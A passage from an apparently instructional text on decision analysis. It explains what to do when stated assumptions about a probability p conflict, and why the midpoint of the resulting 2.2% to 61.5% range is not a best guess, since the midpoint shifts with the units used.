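Where the table shows an empty set, no value of *p* fits, so at least one assumption must be false. The executives may be far more skeptical than the 80% reference, or the firm may have wanted to spend more and been unable to. The analyst should report the conflict.

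Loosening the limit until the assumptions fit together would hide the conflict between them. The smallest limit compatible with the 80% reference is 0.090. Setting the limit 20% above that, as Chen and colleagues did in their illustration, gives a range of 59.7% to 61.5%, which is narrow only because the assumptions are barely compatible.

The assumptions don't favor the midpoint of 2.2–61.5%, about 32%, so it isn't a best guess. The midpoint also depends on the units. With five-year equipment and the constant yearly chance assumed earlier, the range for *p* corresponds to a yearly chance of 0.44% to 17.4%, whose midpoint implies a *p* of 37%. It also corresponds to a median wait of 3.6 to 158 years, whose midpoint implies a *p* of 4%.

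The midpoint, 32%, is a reasonable choice only for someone who must name a single figure and wants to limit the largest possible error in *p*, which it keeps to about 30 percentage points. Someone making a decision can instead check whether they would choose the same action at 2.2% and at 61.5%. If they would, they don't need a single figure.
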